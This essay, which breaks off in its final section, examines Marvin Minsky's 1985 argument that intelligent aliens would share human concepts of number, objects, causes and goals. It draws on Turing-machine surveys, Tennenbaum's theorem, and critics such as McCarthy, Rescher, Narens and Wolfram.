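# Minsky's argument that alien intelligences would think like us

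## What Minsky claimed, and the question he was answering

Marvin Minsky's *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) is a short essay on whether humans and intelligent aliens could converse. Minsky (1927–2016) was an American computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. He argued that we could converse with aliens, "provided they are motivated to cooperate", because they would think in ways similar to ours, however different their origins.

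Minsky gave two reasons, one of them economic. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it needs ways to represent its situation and to work on that representation. Minsky concluded that every intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, and must be able to remember the procedures it works out for reaching those goals. The notion of an object helps a mind manage space and what fills it, and the notion of a goal helps it manage its time. He thought aliens would have both notions because they are easy to evolve and no alternative to either seems as easy.

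Minsky's sparseness principle is that when fairly simple processes produce two similar things, "those things will tend to be identical". If that is right, the simplest ideas have few close variants, and any two minds that try simple ideas before complicated ones will find the same ones. His worked example was arithmetic, which he backed with an experiment on small Turing machines (minimal computers that follow a table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape). He suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals also have few close variants, but he argued this only for number.

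Minsky also used sparseness to explain how people understand each other, which on his account is an easier version of the problem of understanding aliens. Two people may agree that a leaf is green and still wonder whether one of them sees what the other would call blue. Minsky replied that if nobody could tell two meanings apart from outside, one is probably far more complicated than the other, and both people will have built the simpler one first.

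### Publication and versions

The essay came out twice in 1985. The computer magazine *Byte* printed it in its April issue on artificial intelligence, which Phil Lemmons introduced in *Artificial Intelligence* (1985). Cambridge University Press published it in Edward Regis's collection *Extraterrestrials* (1985), apparently under another title. The documentation site Kairos, in its entry *Minsky, Marvin*, lists the chapter as "Why intelligent aliens will be intelligible", on pages 117 to 128.

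The order of the two printings is unclear. MIT's *A Minsky Bibliography* lists the essay both as reprinted from the book and as reprinted in *Byte*, so it doesn't identify an original. The *Byte* printing seems to have appeared first. Open Library dates the Cambridge hardcover of *Extraterrestrials* to 13 September 1985, five months after the *Byte* issue. But the book's Library of Congress number begins with 84, which suggests that its cataloguing had started in 1984. Minsky may well have written the essay for Regis and let *Byte* run it while the book was in press.

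The wording also varies between the two texts that survive on MIT's servers, though the argument is the same. One is dedicated to the memory of the mathematician Hans Freudenthal, who died in 1990, so somebody edited that copy years after publication. The time people needed to work out how to fly is "hundreds of person-years" in that copy and tens in the plain-text one. The plain-text copy ends slightly more confidently, with the claim that we "should be able to" communicate basic facts of biology with aliens. In the dedicated copy, such facts only "might" be among the ideas we share.

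### Lincos, a cat and a computer

The practical problem behind the essay was what to put in a message to someone who shares no language with the sender. In 1960, Freudenthal had proposed Lincos (short for *lingua cosmica*), a language that a recipient could in principle learn from the radio signal alone. It starts with repeated pulses that stand for the natural numbers, then introduces signs for "greater than", "less than", "equals" and "plus". According to Wolfram Science's *Messages to send [to extraterrestrials]*, Freudenthal based the language on predicate logic (a formal notation for statements about all or some of the things in a class) and tried to build up to mathematics, then science, then human affairs.

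All of this depends on the first lesson. A recipient with no notion of number would hear only pulses. Freudenthal had to assume that recipients would have that notion, and Minsky's 1985 essay can be read as an attempt to explain why they would. Minsky made this connection himself. His intuition was that sparseness would support the logical, mathematical and physical parts of Lincos, and even the miniature models with which Freudenthal meant to discuss social and administrative matters.

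He had been more critical of Lincos in September 1971, at a conference that the American and Soviet academies of sciences sponsored at the Byurakan observatory in Soviet Armenia. The proceedings appeared as Carl Sagan's *Communication with extraterrestrial intelligence (CETI)* (1973). Oberhaus (2019), in *Hitting the Books*, recounts an exchange there about self-explanatory messages. A Soviet delegate named Kuznetzov suggested transmitting a drawing of a cat, with the frequency, timing and intensity of the signal serving as the three coordinates of each point. Minsky wanted neither the drawing nor Lincos, which he called "very difficult-to-decode". He said that in one area "we can send the cat itself", explaining that "we can transmit computers".

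He envisioned a set of instructional pictures showing how to build a computer and what program to run on it, with logic diagrams to clear up doubtful points. Oberhaus explains that a picture may reach its audience distorted, for instance if the recipient's planet has a different refractive index from Earth's, and a distorted picture of a cat represents the cat poorly. But a computer depends only on which part connects to which, so a stretched or bent wiring diagram still describes the same machine.

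McConnell (2004), in *Algorithmic Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, credits Minsky's 1971 talk with the first proposal to send an algorithm instead of fixed data, for example one that generates the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. McConnell's own scheme turns a mathematical language into a general programming language by adding conditional branching ("if this, go there") and a memory to read and write. The recipient could then question a program on the spot instead of waiting years for each reply from Earth. But McConnell's primer still begins with true and false sums such as 1 + 2 = 3. Sending a program makes the message richer, but it still assumes, as Freudenthal did, that the recipient already has numbers and can follow a rule.

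### McCarthy's version of the claim

The idea that aliens would reason as we do was already circulating among artificial intelligence researchers. John McCarthy of Stanford University, who had started MIT's artificial intelligence project with Minsky in the late 1950s, set it out in *Possible Forms of Intelligence*, a paper whose surviving file dates from July 1971, two months before Byurakan. McCarthy (1971) wrote that "the mechanisms of intelligence are mostly objective" and depend on the problem being solved rather than on whether a human, a machine or a Martian is doing the thinking.

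McCarthy's evidence came from programming computers to play board games. A player using the alpha-beta heuristic stops analysing a move once a single reply shows that it is worse than an alternative already examined. Human players do this without thinking about it, and the first programmers failed to notice that it was necessary. McCarthy could not imagine an effective general game player, alien or otherwise, that did without it. His second example was Go, which has 361 possible first moves and 360 replies to each. Nobody can follow every line of play, so human players divide the board into regions and analyse each one separately. McCarthy expected that a competent program would have to do something similar.

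McCarthy's alpha-beta example has not held up well. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go in 2017, used a different kind of search that concentrates on the lines of play a neural network rates as promising. It still searched a tree of moves, so McCarthy's broader point about search holds up better than his example. Minsky's argument could have the same weakness, since a method can seem necessary merely because nobody has found another yet.

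McCarthy was much more cautious about what other minds would want, where he saw "much greater possibilities for difference." A very intelligent organism might be motivated roughly as a dog is, solving problems when hungry or thirsty and otherwise lying down. Another might be driven by curiosity, and a third might want to convert as much of the universe as possible into its own substance. All three seemed stable to him, though he could not say which might evolve. He therefore gave different answers to whether other minds would share our concepts and methods and whether they would share our aims. Minsky's essay addresses the first question. The second comes up at the start, where Minsky makes it a condition that the aliens are motivated to cooperate, but he does not argue that they would be.

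The essay does not make clear whether Minsky had McCarthy's paper in mind. His only two references are to Freudenthal's book and the work of Douglas Lenat, whose program AM had rediscovered principles of arithmetic.

### What counts as intelligent

Part of the essay is a dialogue with an imaginary critic, who demands a precise definition of intelligence. Minsky refuses to give one and says he will use the word as people usually do, to mean "the ability to solve hard problems", such as those a species must solve to build spaceships and long-distance communication systems. The critic then asks what makes a problem hard. We assume that building the Pyramids took intelligence, the critic says, yet coral animals build on a larger scale, and the critic asks whether we should therefore expect to talk to coral.

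Minsky answers that the coral only appears to be solving a problem, because "Speed is what distinguishes intelligence." Evolution, rather than any individual bird, discovered how to fly, and it took a trillion bird-years, while people took a few hundred person-years. A person might take several years to work out how to build an oriole's nest or a beaver's dam, but no oriole or beaver could learn to do it without the machinery that its genes construct in its brain. That machinery does only one job and can't be applied to a wide range of new problems, an ability Minsky considers the other half of intelligence.

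Minsky's comparison is imprecise. A trillion divided by a few hundred makes people billions of times faster, but he goes on to mention "trillions". The inventors of aircraft also had birds to watch. Neither problem weakens his contrast between a lineage that finds solutions by chance over many generations and an individual that finds them within a lifetime.

What makes such speed possible? Minsky names seven ingredients that he expects in any intelligent alien:

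- subgoals, which break a hard problem into simpler ones;
- sub-objects, which allow descriptions in terms of parts and relations;
- cause-symbols, for explaining how things change;
- memories of similar problems;
- economics, meaning the efficient allocation of scarce resources;
- planning, which organises the work before the details are filled in;
- self-awareness, "to provide for the problem-solver's own welfare".

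Most of these were standard in the artificial intelligence of the time, and several match what McCarthy had found in game-playing. Self-awareness differs from the others because it concerns the thinker's own welfare, and Minsky means much less by it than philosophers usually mean by consciousness. He himself raises the obvious objection that these might be an arbitrary few out of countless unknown possibilities, and he offers the two arguments in reply.

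The definition may settle the question before either argument begins, and in one place I think it does.

The critic asks whether storms and streams might be intelligent in ways of their own. Minsky answers that calling them intelligent makes no sense unless one can say how their intelligence is similar to ours. Anyone who accepts that rule has already granted that all intelligences resemble ours in some respect.

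The spaceship test is easier to defend. The essay concerns beings we might meet or hear from, and a species with neither ships nor transmitters will not be among them. The test also doesn't make Minsky's conclusion trivial, since he still has to argue that a species which builds spaceships must think in terms of objects, causes and goals. But it narrows his claim from every intelligence to every intelligence capable of advanced engineering. A preprint on the evolution of cognition, *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, suggests how much that could leave out. It presents the case that life elsewhere may well become as complex as life on Earth and may include good problem-solvers, but is unlikely to produce people with self-awareness and cognitive ability comparable to ours. If so, most clever aliens would fall outside Minsky's argument. Minsky briefly allows a wider test when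 he remarks that an animal able to learn its way through unfamiliar and difficult problems would be worth trying to talk to, but he does not pursue it.

### The limits Minsky set

Minsky warns in the opening paragraph, "My arguments for this are very weak." He then proposes to pretend, for brevity, that things are clearer than they are, which partly explains the confident tone of what follows.

He also restricts the arguments to "relatively early stages of mental evolution", when beings still care about survival, communication and control over the physical world. Aliens who had gone far beyond that might have concerns we could not understand, so communication might fail. Even then, he hopes they would keep some mechanism for tracking the space and time they use, and that this could serve as a kind of universal currency.

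This restriction fits poorly with the spaceship test. Humans have had radio for little more than a century, so almost any civilisation we heard from would have had it for longer, perhaps much longer. The aliens we are most likely to meet are therefore the ones about whom Minsky claims least, and the essay offers only the hope of a shared currency with them.

The last limit is complexity, since Minsky writes that "at some point sparseness has to fail" because complicated things allow all kinds of variations. He guessed that, beyond arithmetic, aliens would share our ideas of utility, linear approximation and simple program-like processes, and that these would be enough to discuss trade. But he distrusted introspection as a guide to which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy to us only because complex brain machinery handles it without our noticing, and some aliens might find it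 astonishing. To find out which other ideas are isolated enough to share, he looked to faster computers and a longer search through the simplest possible machines.

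## Why a search through simple programs would find arithmetic

Minsky had made one such search in the early 1960s, with machines small enough to examine one by one. In the 1985 essay, the result supports his claim about number. Jeffrey Watumull and Noam Chomsky later reused it in an argument about language.

A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and its entire program is a table of what to do in each state for each symbol. At each step, it reads the symbol under the head and looks up which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. Suppose the entry for state A and symbol 0 is "write 1, move right, stay in A". If the machine starts in state A on a tape full of 0s, it prints an endless row of 1s and never uses the rest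 of its table.

With s states and k symbols, a table has ks entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. There are 2ks ways to fill each entry (k symbols, two directions, s next states), so there are (2ks)^(ks) possible tables. With two symbols, that makes 8⁴ = 4,096 tables for two states, 12⁶ = 2,985,984 for three, and 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, for four.

### What Minsky and Bobrow found

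Minsky set out to explore every possible process by writing down these tables one after another. Their number soon grew too large for him to finish, but he and his student Daniel Bobrow got through the first few thousand. Some machines halted, many erased their input, and most soon began repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all lengthened a string of symbols by one, over and over.

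Minsky called these A-machines and considered them the seeds of arithmetic. A B-machine would be a process similar but not identical to counting. He found no B-machines, and inferred that even the simplest one must be so complicated that no brain would be likely to imagine it before finding many A-machines.

Little is recorded about this experiment. Wolfram Science's *History [of Turing machines]*, a note to Stephen Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*, dates it to about 1961 and reports that it covered all 4,096 two-state, two-symbol machines. According to Brady's *The Busy Beaver Game and the Meaning of Life*, Minsky announced in a 1962 footnote that he and Bobrow had ruled out a universal machine (one that can run any program) of that size. Margenstern's *Turing Machines with Two Letters and Two States* (2010) adds that Minsky never published the proof, which he thought unreadable because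 it had so many cases. Minsky and Bobrow therefore seem to have been looking for universal machines, and the claim about counting is a recollection from more than twenty years later.

Minsky also gave no test for telling a counting machine from a looping one. The machine that prints an endless row of 1s could go in either group.

Later work supports Minsky's claim that these machines do little. Margenstern reports that Manfred Kudlek classified all the two-state, two-symbol machines and found their computations more or less trivial, with one exception. A student project described on the Wolfram Summer School's *Nicholas Ourusoff* (2004) page gave the machines an explicit halting state, which raised the number of cases to 20,736. They computed 963 distinct functions, all simple. Neither result shows that the interesting machines all perform counting.

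### Larger surveys

Joosten, Soler-Toscano and Zenil (2011), in *Program-size versus Time complexity*, ran every two-symbol machine with two or three states on the inputs 0 to 20. They wrote each input as a row of 1s, like tally marks, on a tape with a right-hand end, and a machine halted when its head ran off that end. The two-state machines computed 74 distinct functions and the three-state machines 3,886. Half the machines in each group stopped after one step. Of the two-state machines, 1,055 left the tape unchanged, and most of the others crossed the input once and came back.

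Wolfram Science's *[One-sided] Turing machines* covers the same rule tables with the input in binary. The last three columns below show how many machines add 1, 2 or 3 to a binary input.

| States | Rule tables | Functions, tally input | Functions, binary input | x + 1 | x + 2 | x + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 74 | 351 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,985,984 | 3,886 | about 36,392 | 8,934 | 14 | 0 |

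As Minsky would have hoped, a random search through the three-state machines would find "add one" more than 600 times as often as "add two". But Wolfram Science reports that machines computing almost the same function are quite common. Machines 1507 and 1511, for example, give different outputs for only part of the range of inputs. If the sparseness principle covered every simple process, such pairs should be rare. Minsky could answer that most of these functions only shuffle digits and have no use, so their near-duplicates don't matter. He could then keep the principle for counting, but he would have to concede that it doesn't hold for simple processes in general.

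The largest survey so far comes from the Busy Beaver game, in which the goal is to find the machine of a given size that runs longest on a blank tape before halting. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that a machine with five states and two symbols can run for at most 47,176,870 steps before it halts. They cut 16.7 trillion rule tables down to 181,385,789 by skipping duplicates and entries that a machine never reaches, then determined whether each remaining machine halts.

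They estimate that about 80% of these machines end up repeating one pattern while drifting along the tape. "Bouncers" sweep back and forth across a pattern that grows steadily, and many of Minsky's A-machines would probably fall into this class. "Counters" run through the numbers, some in base 2 or base 3 and others in a notation that uses sums of Fibonacci numbers, in which 17 is 13 + 3 + 1. Other machines draw fractals, and one behaves chaotically for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop.

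So some interesting five-state machines do not count. Others still do, and their different notations all describe the same numbers. Five machines that Blanchard and colleagues call "shift overflow counters" come closer to what Minsky meant by a B-machine. Each keeps two binary counters and adds to them in an orderly way until one overflows, which sets off a much messier reset phase. These five were among only 13 machines that needed individual proofs. Brady had already found an ordinary counter with three states, so plain counting appears in smaller machines than these odd variants do, as Minsky predicted.

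### From machines to minds

Minsky's inference from the experiment to alien minds runs as follows:

1. Small sets of rules are few, though each can generate a vast world of consequences.
2. Most variations on such a world have no small set of rules behind them, so a simple process has no near neighbours that are also simple.
3. Evolution tries combinations of simple things first, because any other search would be hopelessly inefficient.
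4. Every evolving mind therefore meets counting early, and it is the same counting each time.

Small rule sets are scarce. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of forty 0s and 1s, too many for each to have its own machine among 4,096. But this scarcity doesn't guarantee that simple things differ greatly from one another, as the near-duplicate machines show. Minsky conceded that the reason was "hard to make" precise, since whether two ideas are similar depends on what one wants to use them for.

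Simplicity also depends on the machine. Computer scientists usually measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. According to TalkOrigins, a website about evolution, the choice of machine often matters little because a universal machine can run another machine's program if it first receives a description of that machine. The description adds a fixed length, which is negligible for a program of a million symbols.

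For tiny programs, the extra digits needed to translate from one machine to another can matter more than anything else. Twelve binary digits are enough to pick out one of 4,096 rule tables. The universal machine that Minsky built in 1962 has 28 entries in its table and takes about 163 digits to specify by the same reckoning. If translation adds anywhere near that many digits, a process that comes first on one machine could come far down the list on another.

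In the surveys, the same 4,096 tables yield 74 functions or 351, depending on the input notation. Joosten and colleagues proved that with binary input and a one-ended tape, every function these machines compute adds a constant, which can differ between groups of inputs. A machine that halts has visited only some of the digits and leaves the rest unchanged, so all inputs that share the visited digits change by the same amount. Much of the adding in the table above therefore comes from the notation.

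Minsky proved that a machine with a finite set of states and two unlimited counters is universal (Lipton, 2009, *Minsky Did Theory*). Counting is therefore enough for any computation, and "add one" is a basic instruction on such a machine. This supports his argument by making it less likely that counting looks simple only because Turing machines happen to suit it, but it doesn't show that counting comes early in a search on every machine a brain might resemble.

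### Whether evolution favours simple things

Evolution modifies existing organisms and keeps whatever helps them reproduce, simple or not, rather than trying programs from shortest to longest. Minsky compared his search to the experiments of Stanley Miller and Harold Urey, in which basic chemicals formed simple molecules first, but he offered no mechanism that would make mutation also produce simple results first.

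In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Iain Johnston, Kamaludin Dingle and colleagues treat a genome as a program and mutations as random edits to it. A simple, repetitive structure needs few instructions, so the rest of the genome can vary without changing the structure. Many different genomes therefore build the same simple structure, and mutation often produces it before selection acts. They found this bias toward simplicity in protein complexes, in folded RNA and in a model of a gene network.

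Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis had put the general idea into a formula in 2018. The probability that random inputs produce an output x is at most about 2^(−aK(x) − b), where K(x) estimates the length of the shortest description of x, and a and b depend on the system. Each extra unit of complexity lowers this upper bound by the same factor. A simple output can still be rare, because its probability may be far below the bound.

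Minsky's argument needs a similar bias toward simplicity, and small Turing machines show one, since a quarter of the two-state machines leave the tape unchanged. But the biological evidence concerns molecules and gene networks, and applying it to ideas is an analogy. It also covers only how likely a simple form is to appear, while whether a lineage keeps that form depends on whether it is useful.

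### Trying to bend arithmetic

Minsky's other evidence is that attempts to alter arithmetic fail. He asks the reader to leave out the number 4. Counting then goes 1, 2, 3, 5, and 2 + 2 has to be 5. That makes 5 an even number, along with 7 and 9, and the only consistent value for 5 + 5 is 9. Minsky is right that this attempt fails, because every number from 5 upwards takes over the role of the one before it and only the names change.

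Minsky then treats 139 and 145 as the same number. Subtracting 139 from both gives 0 = 6, so 4 + 5 becomes 3. This is arithmetic modulo 6, in which only the remainder after division by 6 matters. Minsky calls such systems "utterly useless for keeping track of real things". Arithmetic modulo 6 does fail for counting sheep, since flocks of 3 and 9 would get the same number. But people keep track of time with clocks, which work modulo 12 or 24, and with days of the week, which work modulo 7.

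His derivation also depends on subtraction. Someone who only adds and multiplies can accept that 139 equals 145 without changing any smaller number. They count normally up to 138 and then cycle through 139 to 144, so 100 + 100 equals 140. The usual rules of addition and multiplication still hold.

That system is contrived, but the version with 3 = 4 is very simple. It has only nothing, one, two and many, and adding one to many gives many. It would serve an animal that needs to know only whether it faces one rival, two or a crowd. So at least one simple and useful process resembles arithmetic without being identical to it. Minsky could reply that his argument excludes this process, because he locates the A-machine inside "every other process which can generate an endless chain of different things", and a count that stops at "many" generates no such chain. But then his claim covers only minds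 that count without limit, and he would need a further reason to expect every intelligence to do so.

Minsky's last example comes from his schooldays. When he learned that minus times minus is plus, he spent days trying to invent numbers with three signs instead of two. He concluded that nobody finds such systems because "they simply don't exist," but the Eisenstein integers look very much like one.

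Their signs are 1, ω and ω², with ω × ω² = 1 and 1 + ω + ω² = 0. One can picture them as steps in three directions, 120 degrees apart, so that one step in each direction leads back to the start. Ordinary signs work the same way with two directions, since 1 + (−1) = 0. The sum 5 + 3ω + 4ω² simplifies to 2 + ω², because three complete sets of steps cancel out. The product of 2 + ω and 1 + ω² is 3 + ω + 2ω², which also simplifies to 2 + ω². The familiar laws of addition and multiplication hold.

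Minsky could fairly reply that the Eisenstein integers extend ordinary arithmetic rather than competing with it. They contain the ordinary integers, including the negative ones, because −1 is ω + ω². He counted four signs in the complex numbers (1, −1, i and −i), and by that count the Eisenstein integers have six. They also aren't all plain quantities with one of three signs attached, since 1 + ω lies in none of the three directions. If the young Minsky wanted a system in which every number was such a quantity, he was right that none exists. Aliens who started with Eisenstein integers would still share our whole numbers, but they might disagree with us about which numbers are basic.

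### Tennenbaum's theorem

Minsky summed up his thesis by saying that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it "or else unthinkably complicated and arbitrary." The strongest support for this is a theorem Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959, which the essay doesn't mention.

The theorem concerns the Peano axioms, the standard rules for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. They include induction, the principle that if something is true of zero, and is true of the next number whenever it is true of a given one, then it is true of all numbers. In their usual logical form, these axioms fit both the ordinary numbers and "non-standard" systems, which contain all the ordinary numbers plus further numbers larger than all of them.

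Tennenbaum showed that no program can add or multiply in any nonstandard system that obeys the Peano axioms, even if one labels the system's members 0, 1, 2 and so on. Some systems have too many members to label this way, so a program cannot work with them at all. "Unthinkably complicated" is therefore an understatement, since these alternatives cannot be computed. Any arithmetic that obeys the Peano axioms and that a machine can perform is the same as ours except for the names of the numbers.

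The theorem depends on induction, however. One system without induction consists of zero and all expressions such as X² − 3X + 5, with whole-number coefficients and a positive leading coefficient. School algebra is enough to add and multiply them, and they obey the ordinary rules for adding, multiplying and comparing sizes if X counts as larger than every ordinary number. But X is neither even nor odd, which induction would rule out.

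In 1964 John Shepherdson constructed a computable rival that even satisfies induction for the simplest kind of formula, those that don't use "for every" or "there exists". It contains positive numbers x and y with x² = 2y², which is impossible in ordinary arithmetic. So a mind that never reasons by full induction could use a computable rival, and counting sheep requires no induction. In practice these systems would hardly interfere with a conversation, since they too begin with 0, 1, 2, 3 and differ from ordinary arithmetic only beyond every number that anyone could reach by counting.

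### Whether a mind must have numbers at all

The argument so far concerns what arithmetic must be like for a mind that has it, but Stephen Wolfram (2021), in *How Inevitable Is the Concept of Numbers?*, questions whether every mind would have it. Counting things requires seeing them as separate and as the same kind of thing. Someone who knows each of their dogs by name and character may never have a reason to treat them as "just dogs".

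Wolfram's deeper reason is that many simple rules produce behaviour that nobody can predict except by running every step. Numbers help where there is a shortcut, and even there they are only one kind of shortcut. For instance, one can predict a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself by using the binary digits of the step number, while hardly treating that number as a quantity. He thinks observers like us look for such shortcuts because of how we experience the world, and that this makes numbers inevitable for us. A society run by computers might have less use for numbers. It could replace trains that run every fifteen minutes with vehicles sent wherever people needed them, in a pattern with no simple numerical description.

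In *Would aliens understand lambda calculus*, Petricek (2018) imagines minds with even less reason to count. A swarm living in the turbulent gas of a giant planet might never meet a sharp boundary between one thing and another. A single ocean-sized being, like the one in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, might have only the number one. The ocean is the less convincing example, because even a solitary mind has successive thoughts it could count.

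Wolfram grants that aliens who arrive in a starship probably see the world fairly similarly to us, and that this may make numbers inevitable for them too. Minsky was writing about those aliens, so he and Wolfram disagree less than Wolfram's title suggests.

The harder problem for Minsky is that a system can contain a counting process without having any concept of number. An A-machine makes a string longer and a tree adds a ring every year, but neither has that concept. Minsky wrote that A-machines "must be the early seeds" of our ideas about arithmetic, but he did not explain how those ideas would develop from them. A mind with the concept can apply the same tally to sheep, days and its own steps, and can recognise when two tallies match. To do this, it must already divide the world into separate things, an assumption Minsky defended on grounds of economy.

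## Why any mind would need objects, causes and goals

Minsky's defence of that assumption starts with the burden of having a brain. Every piece of mental machinery makes an animal need more food and move more clumsily, so the animal gains by using the same piece for many jobs. It can do this if it sees the world as separate things, because it can then apply all its machinery to each part of a situation in turn.

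The argument also depends on no two situations being exactly alike. If a wolf remembered each hunt only as a whole, no past hunt would ever match the current one, because the light, the wind and the ground always differ. Past hunts can help the wolf only if it treats some aspects of the world as staying the same while others change. Minsky used "objects" to mean any pieces of description that recur in this predictable way, not only solid things.

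### What grouping saves

Minsky pointed out that a scene with 50 features has a quadrillion subsets of features. The count is 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion, because each feature is either present or absent. An animal that met a new subset every second would need about 36 million years to meet them all.

Suppose the 50 features belong to ten objects with five features each. Each object has 2⁵ = 32 possible states, so an animal that learns about the objects separately has only 10 × 32 = 320 cases to learn. If all ten are sheep, what it learns about one applies to the others, and 32 cases may be enough.

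Grouping features into objects works only if the objects don't affect one another much. If any two of them can interact, there are 45 pairs with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states each, or 46,080 cases in all. That is still manageable, but if an outcome depends on all 50 features at once, no grouping helps. The economics argument therefore depends on a fact about the world, that most effects are local, as well as a fact about brains. Minsky recognised this when he recommended describing complicated things by parts "within which the effects of actions tend to be localized." Any aliens who learn from experience presumably live in a world with such parts.

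### Causes and goals

Knowing which features recur helps an animal only if it can connect them with something it can do. On Minsky's account, calling x a cause of Y means that x is a feature that helps predict which actions lead to Y. A cock's crow predicts the sunrise but is not a cause of it, because waking the cock early does not bring the sun up. An animal that knows which features make a difference can plan by trying out a chain of actions in its head before risking any of them.

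Planning also requires a way of choosing what to do next. Minsky turned to the General Problem Solver for this, a program that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s. It compares the present situation with the desired one, picks a difference and looks for an action that reduces it. If something prevents that action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal.

Suppose a woman wants to reach an island. Her goal differs from her present situation in where she is, and a boat would reduce that difference, but her boat leaks. Her new goal is to fix the leak. Pitch would seal the hole, but hers is cold and hard, so her next goal is to soften it, which she can do at once by lighting a fire. Each problem is easier than the one it replaced, and once she has solved the last one, she can work back to the first.

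Minsky admitted that he saw "no way to prove" that every intelligence must work like this. He relied on the lack of any other idea as powerful, which is weaker support now than in 1985. The game-playing program AlphaZero does not use a list of differences to reduce, but it still ranks outcomes and chooses its moves accordingly. The general idea of a goal has therefore held up better than the specific method of reducing differences.

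### Seeing everything at once

The critic in Minsky's essay asks why aliens couldn't perceive whole scenes as a steady flow, without breaking them into "clumsy things with properties". Minsky replies that enthusiasts for such holism ignore its drawbacks, and he uses holographic memory as an example. A hologram spreads the record of a scene over a photographic plate, so each part of the plate carries some information about the whole scene.

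Minsky wrote that holograms store no more than other methods given the same resources. They make it easy to check whether one picture contains a copy of another, but hard to check whether a picture contains two smaller pictures in some relation, such as a cup on a table. Two holograms also fail to match unless their scenes are almost identical, so a mind that relied on them would be no better off than the wolf that never recognises a hunt.

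Minsky probably underestimated holographic memory. In the 1990s Tony Plate designed a version that stores relations. To record that a dog bit a man, it combines a pattern for "dog" with a pattern for "biter", combines "man" with "bitten", and adds the results together. The record is spread out as in a hologram, but one can still recover "dog" as the biter. Plate's scheme works because it starts from separate parts, so it still supports Minsky's main point.

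### Rescher's jellyfish

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher made an opposing case in *Extraterrestrial Science*, which appeared in the same collection as Minsky's essay. He argued that science is an interaction between nature and the beings who investigate it, and that their physical, biological and social makeup shapes the result. Aliens would study the same nature as we do, but their science might be as inaccessible to us as the science of our own remote future.

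In *The Realm of Facts*, Rescher (2020) illustrated this with jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea with few solid objects. Their arithmetic might deal only with more and less, and their geometry with structures rather than sizes or shapes. Intelligent porpoises might have sophisticated hydrodynamics and no crystallography, and mole-like creatures might never think of optics. Human astronomy owes much to our living on the surface of a planet, having eyes, and depending on crops that follow the seasons.

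Rescher considered the reply that common problems lead to common solutions, but he denied that aliens would share our problems. He argued that creatures with different senses and needs ask different questions about nature. This is a good objection to the claim that aliens would have the same physics as ours. It is weaker against Minsky's argument, which starts from a more general problem. The jellyfish face that problem too, since they also have limited brains and never meet the same situation twice.

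Minsky and Rescher agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Rescher stressed that acquiring, storing and retrieving knowledge all take resources. He counted an alien activity as science only if it aimed at explanation, prediction and control, and he doubted that beings without concepts such as space, time, process and unit could have a science. A "unit" is close to an object in Minsky's broad sense.

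Every mind may need to divide the world somehow, but not necessarily the way we do. In Rescher's sea, the recurring pieces might be eddies or layers of warm water. Human weather forecasters already use computer models that divide the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and calculate how each box affects its neighbours. We wouldn't ordinarily call a box of air an object, but this division also keeps effects local.

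Narens (1997) makes a stronger case for solid objects in *Surmising Cognitive Universals for Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, arguing that evolution favours perception of whatever stays the same as circumstances change. People recognise an object from a new angle, partly by mentally rotating it. They also see a grey patch on a white wall as the same grey in bright or dim light, because the ratio of light from the patch to light from the wall stays constant. Such abilities supply the stable features that Minsky's learner needs.

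Narens considered only civilisations that can exchange interstellar messages and put objects into space. They must move rigid bodies around to build their equipment, so they probably have some equivalent of our concepts of a rigid body and the space it moves through. Narens was more doubtful about number, whereas Minsky was surer of number than of objects. A system of axioms can yield every sum and product of particular whole numbers without being able to express the idea of "all the whole numbers", and Narens thought such a system might be enough for technology.

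The argument makes it likely that the spaceship builders Minsky had in mind would share our notion of solid bodies, but it doesn't extend to most of our other categories. Even among humans, Rescher observed, a botanist, a painter and a woodcarver see different things in the same piece of driftwood.

### From things to nouns

Minsky extended the argument to grammar, though he expected this to seem preposterous at first. He guessed that the brain has special machinery for objects, differences and causes, and that our sentences reflect it. Nouns often correspond to objects, and verbs to differences or changes. When we notice a change, we look for a cause and represent it as if it were another object. He thought this was why we say "It soon will start to rain" even though nobody makes it rain. He explained belief in a self the same way, saying that we look for a cause for our own actions and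 call it "I".

The rain example is weak because English grammar requires a subject whether or not the speaker has a cause in mind. A Spanish speaker says "llueve", a verb with no separate subject, and presumably wonders about the causes of rain as much as an English speaker does.

Nested clauses support Minsky's argument better. Anything we can describe can become a single part of another description. "The dog bit Tom" can go inside "Anna knows that the dog bit Tom", and that can go inside a sentence about what Tom thinks Anna knows. The same machinery handles each level, so a mind of fixed size can build thoughts of unlimited complexity. Minsky concluded that aliens who couldn't do this would lack general intelligence, however impressive their other skills. The economics argument applies directly here, but only to how aliens think, since their speech might not show the same nesting.

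### Merge and the Martian language

In 1983 Noam Chomsky thought it highly likely that an alien language would break the rules common to all human ones. According to Universe Today's *Language in the Cosmos I*, he told an interviewer that humans would have to study such a language over generations, "the way that scientists study physics". By 2020 he had changed his mind, partly under Minsky's influence. In *Rethinking universality*, Watumull and Chomsky (2020) suggested that Martian "might not be so different from human language after all."

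Their reason is that the core of grammar may be as simple as a grammar can be. In Chomsky's later theory, sentences come from Merge, an operation that takes two items X and Y and forms the set {X, Y}. Merge can combine "the" and "cat" into {the, cat}, then add "chased" to get {chased, {the, cat}}. It can then join this set to {the, dog}, built separately.

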